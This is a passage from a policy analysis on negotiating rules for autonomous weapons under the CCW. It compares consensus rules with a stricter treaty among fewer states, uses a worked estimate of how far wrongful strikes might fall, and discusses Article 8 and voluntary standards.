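But states can sometimes agree on precise rules by consensus. In 1996, the CCW's parties set exact limits on failure rates for scattered anti-personnel mines. The limits suited at least one major military power, the United States, which already favoured "smart" mines. Precise rules on autonomous weapons will probably need similar backing. A minimum success rate for stop commands could attract armies that already want to recall their own weapons, whereas requiring a human to select every target would restrict any army that uses loitering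 munitions.

### A stronger text among fewer states

States that cannot get a detailed text by consensus could write one without the objectors. Human Rights Watch argued in 2024 that the General Assembly would be a more inclusive forum and could consider ethics, human rights law, proliferation and arms races. The main precedent is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which states adopted at their own conference in Dublin in May 2008.

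A strict treaty with few members could protect more civilians than a weak text that every state accepts, if those members carry out enough of the world's autonomous attacks. Suppose they carry out 30 per cent, wrongful strikes make up the same share of every army's attacks, and the treaty halves its members' wrongful strikes. The worldwide total then falls by 15 per cent. The weak text would have to reduce wrongful strikes everywhere by 15 per cent to do as well, which seems unlikely if it only restates existing duties. But if the treaty's members carry out 5 per cent of the attacks, the total falls by 2.5 per cent, and the weak text might match that.

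The votes suggest that the United States, Russia and Israel, and probably China, would stay out of a protocol at first. 日本時事新聞 argues that a protocol without such countries would restrict Japan's weapons while leaving its neighbours' weapons unregulated. Members under threat may also leave, as Lithuania did when it withdrew from the Convention on Cluster Munitions in March 2025, citing the danger from Russia.

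Not every state that wants a treaty would leave the CCW to get one. South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the discussions elsewhere. India, South Korea and Japan also want to keep the work in the CCW, and Russia called discussion in other forums counterproductive. The number of states that support negotiations in the CCW is therefore an upper estimate of how many would support them in another forum, unless enough states from outside the CCW joined to replace those that stayed behind.

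Panama raised another possibility, Article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The CCW has 128 parties, so the 70 that support negotiations exceed the 65 needed. The conference would then have to adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Article 8 could therefore give supporters the negotiations they were refused in November, but it probably would not remove the veto, because opponents would have a strong argument that adoption still requires consensus.

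A smaller group of states could still be useful without a treaty. Its members could write down the tests, records and limits they all accept, apply them to their own weapons, and publish how each judged the same scenarios. Other governments could adopt the parts that suited them, and the expert group could draw on the results before its 2028 report. The arrangement would not bind Russia or the United States, but neither could veto a precise text that the participating states chose to follow.
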